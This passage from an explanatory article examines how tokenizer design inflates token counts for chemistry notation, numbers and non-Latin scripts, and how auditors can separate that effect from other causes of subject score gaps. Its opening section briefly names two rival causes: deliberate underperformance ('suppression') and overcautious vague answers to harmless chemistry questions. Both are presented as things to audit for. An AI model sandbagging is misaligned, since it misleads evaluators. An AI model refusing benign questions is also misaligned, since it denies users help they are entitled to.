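# How tokenization lowers language model accuracy on chemistry, numbers and non-Latin scripts, and how an auditor can control for it

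## Tokenizers, fertility and the auditor's question

A language model is a program that predicts text. An auditor usually tests one by asking it questions on many subjects and comparing the scores. Suppose a model gets 85% of the biology questions right and 60% of the chemistry questions. This 25-point difference is the subject gap. The auditor has to explain it, and there are at least four possible causes.

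The worrying explanation for a low chemistry score is suppression, where the model answers chemistry questions below its ability, either because the developer made it do so or because it does so on its own. A less worrying explanation is scarce training data. Chemistry may make up a small fraction of the training text (its data share), in which case the model learned less of it. Safety-training spillover is a third explanation, and it is unintended. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and the training can generalize too far, so that a student's harmless question about a solvent gets a vague reply because it resembles a harmful one.

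The remaining explanation is tokenization. A language model works on tokens, which a fixed program called the tokenizer cuts from the text. Each token may be a word, part of a word, a character or a byte. General-purpose tokenizers cut common English prose into pieces that are mostly whole words, but they often cut a chemical formula, a long number or a sentence in Amharic into smaller and odder pieces. The model may do worse for that reason alone.

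Chemistry is hard to audit because all four explanations can hold at once. Some of it is dangerous, much of it is specialized, and it has its own notations. Tokenization is the easiest of the four to inspect. Meister (2026) notes in *TokEval*, a software library for evaluating tokenizers, that measuring a tokenizer on a body of text often takes seconds, while training a language model to see the tokenizer's effect can take days or weeks. The quick measurement shows how finely a tokenizer splits a subject's text, but not whether the splitting lowers accuracy.

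### Byte-pair encoding on five words

Most current models tokenize text with byte-pair encoding, which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a data-compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text for machine translation, where systems with a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words had no entry for a rare name or a long German compound.

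The method starts with single characters as its vocabulary. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. Each join is called a merge. The number of merges is the only setting, and the final vocabulary contains the starting characters plus one token per merge.

Hugging Face's lesson *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* uses a corpus of five words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The first three merges are as follows.

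| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | Runner-up | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | p + u (17) | ug |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | h + ug (15) | un |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | p + un (12) | hug |

To tokenize a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Bug" becomes b + ug, and "unhug", which was not in the corpus, becomes un + hug.

The word "pun" is the most frequent in this corpus, but it is still split into two tokens. The third merge goes to "hug", whose letters occur 15 times when "hugs" is included, and that merge fills the vocabulary. Real tokenizers have far larger vocabularies (OpenAI's o200k has about 200,000 entries), but space is still limited, so strings that were common in the tokenizer's training text become single tokens and everything else is split into pieces.

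### Chunks, bytes and the default cut

In practice, a pre-tokenizer, usually a pattern-matching rule, first cuts the text into chunks, and the tokenizer then merges only inside each chunk. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) explains that this stops the tokenizer from using a vocabulary entry on a string such as "the cat". Because no merge can rejoin separate chunks, a text never has fewer tokens than chunks, however large the vocabulary. A rule written with English in mind can therefore split words in other languages in ways that a larger vocabulary cannot undo. For example, one common pattern cuts Hindi and Nepali words at their vowel signs.

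A tokenizer's vocabulary may also lack a character entirely. The toy vocabulary has no m, so "mug" becomes an unknown token followed by ug, and the m is lost. Byte-level tokenizers avoid this by starting from the 256 possible bytes instead of from letters. Computers store every character as a sequence of bytes, so a byte-level tokenizer never needs an unknown token. It can, however, need many tokens for a short text. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Hindi letter three and an emoji typically four. If the tokenizer has learned no merges for a script, one letter may take three tokens, none of which is a character by itself. Regmi and colleagues observe that byte-level coverage guarantees that a tokenizer can represent every script, but not that it does so efficiently.

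A tokenizer always splits a given string the same way, and this split is called the canonical tokenization. The same vocabulary can allow other splits. In the toy example, "hugs" is canonically hug + s, but h + ug + s and h + u + g + s also spell it. A string of *n* characters has up to 2^(*n*−1) valid splits, since each gap between characters either holds a boundary or does not. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) calls all the other splits non-canonical, and they normally do not appear in a model's training data.

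An auditor can still feed the model non-canonical token sequences if the interface accepts tokens directly, a method called retokenization. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) formalizes this as comparing the model's outputs on different members of the set of all token sequences that decode to a string *x*. The text is identical each time, so any difference in output comes from the segmentation.

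### Fertility

The usual measure of how finely a tokenizer cuts is fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

$$F = \frac{T}{W}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in a text and *W* the number of words. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) credits the measure to Ács (2019) and notes that its minimum is 1, which a tokenizer reaches when its vocabulary holds every word in the text. The toy corpus has 36 words. Spelled out in letters they make 113 tokens, a fertility of 3.14; after three merges they make 62, a fertility of 1.72.

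OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) lists one greeting in 20 languages, with token counts under o200k, the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. The English version, which begins "Hello, my name is GPT-4o", has 17 words and 24 tokens, so *F* = 24/17 = 1.41. The Hindi version also has 17 words but takes 31 tokens, so *F* = 31/17 = 1.82. A word here is any string of characters between spaces. The table adds two more languages, and its last column divides each token count by the English one.

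| Greeting | Words | Tokens (o200k) | Fertility | Tokens relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17 | 24 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 17 | 31 | 1.82 | 1.29 |
| Tamil | 13 | 35 | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Chinese | 1 | 24 | 24.00 | 1.00 |

The tokenizer that o200k replaced split the same Hindi sentence into 90 tokens, a fertility of 5.29, and the English one into 27. A fertility figure therefore means little without the name of the tokenizer.

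Fertility also depends on the text. A common rule of thumb is that one token equals about 0.75 English words, which is a fertility of 1.33. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) drew 10,000 words at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and found only 0.35 to 0.45 words per token across the tokenizers it examined. That is a fertility of roughly 2.2 to 2.9, which is higher because most dictionary words are rare. I expect the fertility of technical text to be closer to the WordNet range than to the rule of thumb, so an auditor should measure it on the actual test questions instead of using a general figure for English.

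The Chinese row shows that fertility is unreliable for languages written without spaces between words. The whole Chinese greeting counts as one word, so its fertility is 24, although it uses exactly as many tokens as the English. Thai, Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Tibetan and Japanese have the same problem, and Regmi and colleagues leave fertility undefined for all of these. The distortion is milder in Tamil, which does put spaces between words but uses 13 words for the greeting where English uses 17. Its fertility is therefore 1.9 times the English value, although its token count is only 1.46 times the English count.

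### What to use instead

Tokens per character can be computed without defining a word. Regmi and colleagues report tokens per 100 characters for the scripts without spaces. However, a character carries more content in some scripts than in others. The Chinese greeting has 34 characters and the English 82, so Chinese takes 0.71 tokens per character and English 0.29, even though the two greetings take the same number of tokens. *Beyond Fertility* (2025), which uses the inverse measure, characters per token, adds that it does not show whether the tokenizer keeps frequent words whole.

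The token premium is better for comparing languages. It takes a parallel text, one that says the same thing in both languages, and divides the token counts:

$$P(\ell) = \frac{N(\ell)}{N(\text{English})}$$

where *N* is the number of tokens that one tokenizer spends on the whole text in a language. The last column of the table above is a premium, though one greeting is a thin basis. On longer texts o200k's premium for Hindi is higher than 1.29: Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, measured 1.61 on translated news, and Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, whose company develops language models, measured 1.53 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Both divide total by total. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) averages the ratio sentence by sentence, which gives short sentences more weight, so figures from different papers need not match exactly.

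Serval also splits the premium into two factors. French news has 1.18 times as many characters as the English original, and o200k uses 1.15 times as many tokens per character in French as in English. Multiplying the two gives a premium of 1.36. He calls this accounting, not a causal explanation, but it separates the length of the translation from how badly the tokenizer handles it.

A premium can look too low for two reasons. First, a tokenizer with no byte fallback may replace a long stretch of text with a single unknown token, which gives a small count for text it has in effect discarded. Câmara found that the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model, replaces up to half of some non-Latin texts in this way, and left those cells blank. Second, a tokenizer may use unusually many tokens for English, and dividing by that inflated count lowers the premium of every other language. *M-GATE* (2026),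 a multilingual benchmark, found that Claude 4.7 and 4.8 average 3.1 characters per token in English, against roughly 4.2 to 4.8 for other tokenizers. Serval saw the same with the tokenizer of the fifth-generation Claude models, which used 84,000 tokens for English news that the other tokenizers encoded in 52,000 to 54,000.

The idea behind the premium applies to subjects as well as languages. An auditor can write the same chemistry question twice, once with the word "ethanol" and once with CCO, which is ethanol in the line notation SMILES, and count the tokens in each version.

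Bits per byte is a different kind of measure, because it scores the model along with its tokenizer. For a text of *B* bytes that the tokenizer cuts into *T* tokens,

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Lower is better. Imagine two models that each assign a 120-byte sentence a total probability of 2^−96. Both score 96/120 = 0.8 bits per byte. If one tokenizer makes 24 tokens of the sentence and the other 48, the models score 4 bits and 2 bits *per token*, and the second looks twice as good only because its pieces are smaller. Dividing by bytes removes that illusion.

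Bits per byte introduces another distortion when used across languages, since three bytes may encode one letter in Hindi but three in English. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, therefore also report bits per sentence on parallel text, which they consider arguably fairer because the content stays fixed. Both measures require the model's token probabilities, so an auditor who sees only finished answers has to rely on counts.

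### How cutting could hurt

In principle none of this has to matter. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, prove that if training always produced a perfect model, adding a token to the vocabulary or leaving it out would not change how well the model predicts the characters that the token spells. Actual models are imperfect, and there are four routes by which the cutting could make them worse:

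- Longer sequences: when the same content takes more tokens, the model has to carry information across greater distances, as Sennrich and colleagues noted, and less content fits into the fixed number of tokens that it can take in at once.
- Rarely trained pieces: a model learns what each token means from the token's occurrences in training, so a token that seldom occurs gets few corrections and may stay close to noise.
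- Hidden characters: the model receives an identifying number for each token and not the letters inside it, which, as Zheng and colleagues explain, obscures the spelling.
- Boundaries that do not match the content's structure: Llama 3.1's tokenizer cuts 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0, which does not line up with thousands and millions.

The second route is hard to distinguish from one of the rival explanations, scarce training data. Byte-pair encoding allocates vocabulary by frequency, so a subject that is rare in the training text tends to get few tokens of its own and few examples for the model to learn from. A low score does not show which of these caused it. The two problems can occur separately, because a developer may train the tokenizer on one mixture of text and the model on another. For this reason, Meister and colleagues record each language's share of the tokenizer's training text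 and its share of the model's separately. The auditor of a commercial model usually knows neither share.

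## Why some scripts need more tokens for the same text

An auditor who knows neither share can still measure the token premium with only a tokenizer and a parallel text. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues ran 17 tokenizers on FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences that human translators put into 200 languages. On cl100k, the tokenizer of GPT-4 and of ChatGPT at the time, Portuguese needed 1.48 times as many tokens as English, Arabic 3.04 times, Burmese 11.70 times and Shan, a language of Myanmar, 15.05 times. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), Ahia, Kumar and colleagues grouped the counts by script. Languages with a script of their own, such as Telugu and Georgian, took up to five times as many tokens as languages in Latin script.

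cl100k is now an old tokenizer. Serval measured premiums on translated news for the tokenizers of models in wide use in 2026:

| Language | Gemma 3 | o200k (OpenAI) | Tekken (Mistral) | Llama 3 | DeepSeek V3/V4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1.40 | 1.31 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| French | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Arabic | 1.52 | 1.43 | 1.30 | 1.73 | 1.70 | 1.66 |
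| Hindi | 1.34 | 1.61 | 1.84 | 2.63 | 2.90 | 4.56 |
| Khmer | 2.43 | 3.24 | 14.32 | 8.50 | 6.46 | 6.27 |

The GPT-5 models use o200k. The tokenizer files of Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Medium 3.5 give the same counts as the Tekken version in the table. Anthropic does not publish its tokenizer, so Serval used the company's token-counting service and measured premiums of 1.45 for French and 1.15 for Chinese on the fifth-generation Claude models, whose English count is unusually high.

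*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) covers 25 combinations of language and script from India. The median combination needs 4.98 times as many tokens as English on cl100k and 1.82 times as many on o200k, so the newer tokenizer removed most of the excess. Odia and Santali (in its own Ol Chiki script) still need far more tokens than the rest. Odia's ratio fell from 12.48 to 5.01, while Santali's rose slightly to 13.72.

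Hindi needs 1.34 times as many tokens as English for the same text on Gemma 3 and 4.56 times as many on Qwen3, so the language alone can't explain the difference. In *Removable and Irreducible*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested whether some languages have more information to encode. They ran a general-purpose compressor on the FLORES sentences, counting each written unit (a consonant together with its vowel sign, for example) as one symbol. The compressed text was only 2% to 6% longer for the five Indian languages than for English. Nearly all of their extra tokens must therefore come from how computers store the script and how the tokenizer splits it.

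### Bytes per character

Letters in most South and Southeast Asian scripts take three bytes, as in Hindi, while Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic letters take two. A byte-level tokenizer therefore starts with a longer sequence in all of these scripts than in English.

Petrov and colleagues give one of the Shan words for "you" as an example. The word has one consonant and three marks, for a total of four characters and 12 bytes. Three of the characters begin with the same two bytes, and cl100k has a token for that pair. No other merge applies, so the word takes 9 tokens, while the English word "you" takes one.

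Over whole texts, Shan takes 3.94 times as many bytes as English and Burmese 3.51 times as many, a ratio that Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, call the byte premium. It is one of two factors in the token premium:

$$P(\ell) = \frac{B(\ell)}{B(\text{English})} \times \frac{b(\text{English})}{b(\ell)}$$

Here *B* is the number of bytes in the parallel text and *b* is the average number of bytes per token. UTF-8 fixes *B*, so it is the same for every tokenizer. The value of *b* depends on the tokenizer's merges and pre-tokenizer.

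For Nepali, Regmi and colleagues report the bytes per token, and Arimbur and colleagues report the premiums. The first factor calculated from these figures is between 2.54 and 2.57 on cl100k, DeepSeek-V3 and o200k. The second factor is 1.88 on cl100k, 1.16 on DeepSeek-V3 and 0.63 on o200k. It is below 1 on o200k because the average Nepali token covers 7.84 bytes and the average English token 4.95. Good merges can therefore offset most of the extra tokens that UTF-8 would otherwise add.

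Bytes per character are a poor guide to the token premium on newer tokenizers. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two on cl100k, but they tested only eight languages. Five were Indian and three used Latin script, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between those two groups. On the same sentences, Telugu's premium falls from 8.29 on cl100k to 1.93 on o200k, although its byte count is unchanged. Chinese characters, like Telugu characters, take three bytes each, yet DeepSeek's tokenizer needs fewer tokens for Chinese than for English because each Chinese character carries so much content.

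### Merges go to frequent text

A three-byte letter needs two merges to become a single token, and those merges take up the same limited vocabulary slots as merges that build whole English words. If a language is rare in the tokenizer's training text, the vocabulary can fill up before all of the language's letters are single tokens, let alone whole words. Arimbur and colleagues found that Hindi and Marathi text averages about one character per token on cl100k and Qwen2.5.

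Which strings get their own token depends on the text the developer happened to collect. GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for the Japanese name of the god Zeus but needs three for 言, the common character for "say". Petrov and colleagues take this as a sign that odd sources in the training text shape the vocabulary.

Transliteration changes a text's script but not its language. Arimbur and colleagues used Wikipedia text in 12 South Asian languages that native speakers had also written out in Latin letters. On cl100k, the Latin version of the Telugu text needs a quarter as many tokens as the original, because it can reuse pieces that the tokenizer learned from English. On o200k the advantage almost disappears, with the Latin version needing 0.90 times as many. Latin script does not guarantee a low token count, however. Mizo, a language of northeast India written in Latin script, has a premium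 between 1.8 and 2.1 on every tokenizer in the comparison, presumably because few Mizo words were frequent enough to enter the vocabularies.

How much of a premium comes from merges learned on the wrong text? Mandarapu and Kunkunuru trained a small tokenizer for each of their languages on about 1,000 sentences and compared its premium with that of cl100k. The removable fraction is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{matched}} - 1}{P_{\text{cl100k}} - 1}$$

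For Telugu the premium drops from 8.29 to 2.89, so ρ = 1 − 1.89/7.29 = 0.74. The median over the five Indian languages is 0.64. This is probably an underestimate because there was so little training text, and o200k, a large general tokenizer, does better on Telugu than the small specialized one, with a premium of 1.93.

A tokenizer's total vocabulary size is a poor guide to how many tokens it needs for any one language. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) found that Llama 3.3, with 128,000 vocabulary entries, splits the Ukrainian legal term for "responsibility" into 4 tokens. DeepSeek V3, with a vocabulary of the same size, splits it into 8, and Qwen3, with 151,000 entries, splits it into 9. Greek ranges from 2.29 tokens per word on Llama 4 Maverick to 5.73 on Qwen3. Ovcharov's explanation is that Qwen and DeepSeek allocated their entries mainly to English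 and Chinese.

Token counts differ between scripts even when tokenizers are trained on equal amounts of text. Ahia and colleagues found this with tokenizers trained on parallel text, one language per script, with vocabularies from 5,000 to 50,000 entries. Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one of 97 languages, and the premiums still varied widely when each tokenizer had 300 MB of text and the same vocabulary size. The number of spaces a language uses helped to predict its token count, and alone accounted for 16% of the variance. Spaces matter because the pre-tokenizer splits text at them.

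### A pattern that cuts Nepali at every vowel sign

Pre-tokenizers are meant to cut text between words, but Regmi and colleagues found by accident one that cuts inside them. They had built a Nepali-English tokenizer that needed about 4.4 tokens for each Nepali word, and they assumed it had been trained on too little Nepali. They twice raised the Nepali share of its training text and retrained it, but its fertility (the average number of tokens per word) did not change.

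The cause was the pattern that GPT-2 uses to recognize a word, `\p{L}+`, which matches one or more characters that Unicode classifies as letters. This works for English. Nepali uses the Devanagari script, an abugida, in which each consonant letter has a built-in vowel and any other vowel appears as a mark attached to the consonant. Unicode classifies these vowel signs as marks, not letters, which is linguistically correct but makes the pattern stop at every vowel sign. The word नेपाली (*nepālī*, "Nepali") consists of the letters *na*, *pa* and *la*, each followed by a vowel sign, so GPT-2's pattern cuts it into six chunks of one character each. The pattern `[\p{L}\p{M}]+`, which accepts both letters and marks, keeps the word whole.

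No amount of Nepali text can repair this. Let *P*(*s*) be the chunks that the pre-tokenizer makes of a string *s*, and *T*(*s*) the tokens that the tokenizer finally produces. Then

$$|T(s)| \ge |P(s)|$$

Before any merging, each chunk holds at least one token. A merge replaces two neighbouring tokens in the same chunk with one, so it can reduce a chunk to one token but never to none, and it never joins tokens from different chunks. Each chunk therefore ends with at least one token, whatever the vocabulary size, training text or number of merges.

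Running the pattern on some text and counting the chunks per word is enough to find a language's minimum number of tokens per word. For Nepali, the minimum is 4.67 under GPT-2's pattern and 1.14 under the corrected one.

Even a correct floor is useful only if real tokenizers come close to it. Regmi and colleagues tested this by training pairs of tokenizers that differed only in the pattern. Both tokenizers in a pair were trained on the same 2,000 MB of text, half of it English, and each had 65,536 vocabulary entries. Before training, they chose the four languages besides Nepali to cover a wide range of predicted floors.

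| Language | Floor, letters only | Measured, letters only | Measured, letters and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.50 |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.77 |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 2.11 |

All figures are tokens per word. With the letters-only pattern, each tokenizer is about 2% above its floor, because the pattern splits the text at nearly every possible point and leaves the merges almost nothing to join. For Nepali, changing the pattern reduces the count from 4.78 to 1.58.

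### Telling a ceiling from a data shortage

A bad pattern and a shortage of training text both produce high fertility, so fertility alone can't show which is the cause. To separate the two, Regmi and colleagues trained tokenizers with each pattern while raising the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95% in seven steps.

When Nepali's share of the data rose from 5% to 95%, fertility fell from 4.84 to 4.76 (1.7%) with the letters-only pattern and from 1.97 to 1.47 (about 25%) with the corrected one. If scarce text had caused the letters-only pattern's high count, more text should have lowered it much further, so the cause must be earlier in the pipeline. The pattern is also a bigger problem here than scarce text, since the corrected pattern needs less than half as many tokens with 5% Nepali as the letters-only pattern needs with 95%.

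An auditor can't run the sweep on a finished model, because it requires training tokenizers. But if the developer has published the tokenizer, the auditor can read the pattern, compute its floor on the test questions and compare that with the measured token count. A count close to the floor suggests that the pattern is the main reason the text needs so many tokens, while a count far above it suggests that the merges are.

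Regmi and colleagues measured 13 released tokenizers on FLORES-200, along with Arkios, their own. The last two columns give tokens per word.

| Tokenizer | What the pattern keeps together | Vocabulary | Nepali | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | letters only | 50,257 | 10.97 | 1.28 |
| cl100k (GPT-4) | letters only | 100,277 | 6.98 | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5 | letters only | 151,665 | 6.57 | 1.26 |
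| DeepSeek-V3 | letters and marks | 128,815 | 4.29 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3 | letters only | 128,256 | 3.76 | 1.24 |
| Tekken (Mistral NeMo) | letters and marks | 131,072 | 3.17 | 1.27 |
| Gemma 2 | no letter rule | 256,000 | 3.13 | 1.28 |
| Sarvam-1 | no letter rule | 68,096 | 2.66 | 1.50 |
| mT5 | no letter rule | 250,100 | 2.64 | 1.54 |
| o200k (GPT-4o) | letters and marks | 200,019 | 2.32 | 1.23 |
| NLLB-200 | no letter rule | 256,204 | 1.92 | 1.40 |
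| BLOOM | no letter rule | 250,680 | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| Arkios | letters and marks | 65,536 | 1.69 | 1.30 |
| IndicBERTv2 | no letter rule | 250,000 | 1.58 | 1.24 |

The mT5 and NLLB-200 tokenizers drop some characters, so their token counts are misleadingly low. Counts in the English column barely vary among the general-purpose models, so someone who tests only in English would miss these problems.

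**DeepSeek-V3's pattern keeps marks with letters, but its tokenizer still needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word**, more than Llama 3 needs with the letters-only pattern. Its floor is 1.14, so the pattern explains very little of the count. Regmi and colleagues infer from the count that the rest comes from a shortage of Devanagari in the tokenizer's training text. This is consistent with the same tokenizer's 8 pieces for a Ukrainian word and its very low count for Chinese. An auditor who checked only for the faulty pattern would wrongly clear this tokenizer. Arimbur and colleagues compared the files and found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash have the same vocabulary and merges as V3, so the tokenizer is still in use.

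Llama 3's fertility of 3.76 is below the floor of 4.67, which the proof shows is impossible with GPT-2's pattern. This is probably because Llama 3 uses a later version of the pattern, in which a chunk may begin with one character that is neither a letter nor a digit. That character can be the space before a word, but it can also be a vowel sign, which then joins the next letter. As a result, *Nepālī* is split into four chunks instead of six. The proof still applies to the later pattern but gives a lower floor, so an auditor has to compute the floor from the tokenizer's own pattern.

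### How many models and scripts it affects

Regmi and colleagues surveyed the pre-tokenizers of 3,479 popular repositories on Hugging Face. Of the 1,345 text-generation models they could classify, 63.3% have a letters-only pattern, and these account for 72.5% of the downloads. Many repositories are copies or adaptations of the same base model, but even when each distinct tokenizer is counted once, 52.9% have the pattern. Few of the models' developers are likely to have chosen it deliberately, because Hugging Face's software applies it by default, even when the tokenizer's file does not mention it.

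These figures show how common the fault is, not how much harm it does. A model that handles only English loses nothing. Severity also varies with the version of the pattern. Among the most common patterns in the census, GPT-2's original appears in 325 repositories and the later version with the optional first character appears in 756. Some newer releases avoid the fault. Qwen3 has the letters-only pattern, but Qwen3.5 keeps letters and marks together.

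Counting chunks requires no training, so Regmi and colleagues could compare the two patterns on 26 languages. GPT-2's pattern produces more chunks in all 17 languages that use an abugida, from 1.47 times as many in Tibetan to 9.02 times in Thai. The two patterns produce equal counts for text in Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese characters. The ratios for Arabic (1.08) and Hebrew (1.00) are low only because modern prose leaves out most vowel marks. With the marks written in, as in scripture, poetry and textbooks for learners, one sample Arabic sentence had 6.50 times as many chunks, and one Hebrew sentence had 6.14 times as many. A test on news articles would miss this increase because they usually omit the marks.

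### What lowers the premium, and what English pays

Correcting the pattern is the least disruptive repair. In the Nepali pair it raised English fertility by 2.1%, from 1.276 to 1.303. Both patterns split English identically, so the increase comes from the vocabulary, where Nepali words that are now kept whole take slots that English pieces would otherwise have had. English fertility rose by 0.25% at a 5% Nepali share and by 11% at a 95% share. Regmi and colleagues also trained three small models, and the one with the corrected pattern predicted Nepali text better.

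Adding text in the neglected language also helps, with diminishing returns. Serval trained tokenizers with 50,000 entries on French and English parliamentary proceedings and varied only the French share. Raising that share from zero to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising it further to 75% reduced French tokens by another 2.3% but increased English tokens by 3.8%. In the most extreme mixture, the premium fell to about 0.74 because the tokenizer encoded English poorly. Measures of equality across languages can also improve because a tokenizer gets worse at some languages. Meister's library condenses the token counts of all languages into a Gini coefficient, where 0 means perfect equality, and a tokenizer can approach 0 by encoding every language equally inefficiently.

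A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary can encode other scripts efficiently with less of an increase in English tokens, as two tokenizers from the Indian company Sarvam show. Sarvam-1 has 68,096 entries. Its premium is 1.07 for Marathi but 7.41 for Urdu, in Arabic script, and Arimbur and colleagues found that it needs 17% more tokens for English than o200k does. The later Sarvam-30B has 262,144 entries. Its premiums lie between 1.21 and 2.50 on all 25 Indian languages and scripts, and it needs only about 1% more tokens for English than o200k does.

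Developers can also enlarge the vocabulary of an existing model. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, added 32,000 tokens to the 131,072-token vocabulary of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, and average fertility (tokens per word) over eight Indian languages fell from 3.55 to 2.18. The existing tokens stayed the same, so English lost none. The change added 172 million parameters and required further training, in which each new token's vector started as the average of the vectors of the pieces it replaced. When written in Latin letters, the same languages still took 1.84 times as many tokens per word as in their own scripts.

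A larger vocabulary helps a language only if some of the added entries are used for its text. o200k has twice as many entries as cl100k and does no better on Santali. Arnett and colleagues likewise found that giving every language the same larger vocabulary did not reduce the premiums, whereas choosing a suitable size for each language did. Allowing merges across spaces, so that a frequent phrase can become one token, also narrowed the differences and reduced the number of tokens overall. Parity-aware BPE, which Serval mentions among related methods, changes the merge rule to favour languages that the tokenizer compresses poorly. If the vocabulary size is fixed, giving more entries to those languages leaves fewer for English.

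Byte-level models read bytes directly instead of using a learned vocabulary. Rare merges and bad patterns can't hurt them, but the byte premium remains, so Shan still takes nearly four times as many units as English. English text also becomes longer. Its tokens average almost five bytes on current tokenizers, so a model reading single bytes has to process about five times as many units for the same text. Arnett and colleagues describe two attempts to reduce the inequality between languages. MYTE replaces the long byte strings of word parts with shorter codes, but it needs a ready-made dictionary of word parts. MAGNET uses a separate component for each script to predict where boundaries should go, then pools the bytes between boundaries before passing them to the main model.

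## Whether languages with higher fertility get worse answers

Extra tokens make a model slower and more expensive to use in any language. To test whether they also lower accuracy, *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the fertility of 16 African languages with models' exam scores in them. The exam, AfriMMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions professionally translated into each language. It covers elementary mathematics, global facts, high-school geography, high-school microeconomics and international law. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

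They tested 11 models released in 2024 or early 2025, all since overtaken: GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Qwen2.5 32B, Phi-4, Pixtral 12B and Aya 23 35B. Averaged over the models, accuracy in the African languages was 30 points lower than in English and 24 points lower than in French. The fertility analysis covered only ten models because they had no tokenizer for o1-preview.

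### The AfriMMLU regressions

Lundin and colleagues plotted accuracy against fertility (tokens per word) for each model and subject, with one point per language, and fitted a straight line. All 50 lines, from ten models and five subjects, slope downwards. The steepest is for Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics, where each extra token per word is associated with an accuracy 18.5 points lower. The flattest is for DeepSeek R1 in global facts, where the drop is 0.2 points.

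Of the 50 slopes, 24 are statistically significant at the 5% level. Fifty tests at that level would produce two or three false positives on average even if fertility made no difference. Twelve slopes remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Those twelve range from 7.9 to 18.5 points per token.

Fifty downward slopes are weaker evidence than they look, because the same languages appear in every line. A model that handles a language badly in geography usually handles it badly in law too. Ten of the 12 slopes that passed come from four weak models (Phi-4, Qwen2.5 32B, Pixtral and Aya 23), which average between 24% and 39% in the African languages and so are often close to guessing. None come from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek R1, but these stronger models may still be affected.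 With so few languages, GPT-4o's geography slope of 15.1 points has a standard error of 6.8 points, so a real effect could easily miss the threshold.

All of the 16 languages except Amharic use the Latin alphabet, so the regressions cover little of the range that Hindi, Khmer or Burmese would add.

### Scarce text also lowers accuracy

A language with little text on the web, like a rare subject, gets both few merges and few training examples. Accuracy would therefore fall as fertility rises even if splitting words into more tokens did no harm. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim an association between fertility and accuracy, not causation.

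Ukrainian illustrates how scarce text and high fertility go together. Ovcharov measured a mean of 2.66 tokens per word for Ukrainian across six tokenizers, compared with 2.25 for Polish, a related language with about as many speakers. Three large web corpora contain between 2.4 and 5.7 times as much Polish as Ukrainian. The Cyrillic alphabet can't fully explain the difference in fertility, since Bulgarian also uses it and takes only 2.33 tokens per word. The amount of text can't fully explain it either, since one of the corpora has only 1.2 times as much Czech as Ukrainian, yet Czech takes 2.28 tokens per word.

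A little algebra shows what the confounding does to a slope. Suppose that a language's accuracy *A* depends on its fertility *F* and on the amount of text *D* that the model read in it, measured in powers of ten:

$$A = \alpha + \beta F + \gamma D + \varepsilon$$

Here *β* is the effect of the splitting, *γ* is the effect of ten times as much text, and *ε* is everything else, which the calculation assumes is unrelated to fertility. Anyone who leaves *D* out and fits accuracy to fertility alone will on average get the slope

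$$b = \beta + \gamma\delta$$

where *δ* is the change in *D* that goes with one more token per word. More text helps, so *γ* is positive. High-fertility languages have less text, so *δ* is negative, and the product makes the slope steeper than the real effect. To take invented numbers, let each extra token per word cost 2 points, let ten times as much text be worth 10 points, and let each extra token per word go with half a power of ten less text. The fitted slope is then −2 + 10 × (−0.5) = −7 points, more than three times the true cost.

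Putting data share into the regression as a second predictor would help to separate the two effects, where the figures are known.

### The same languages on different subjects

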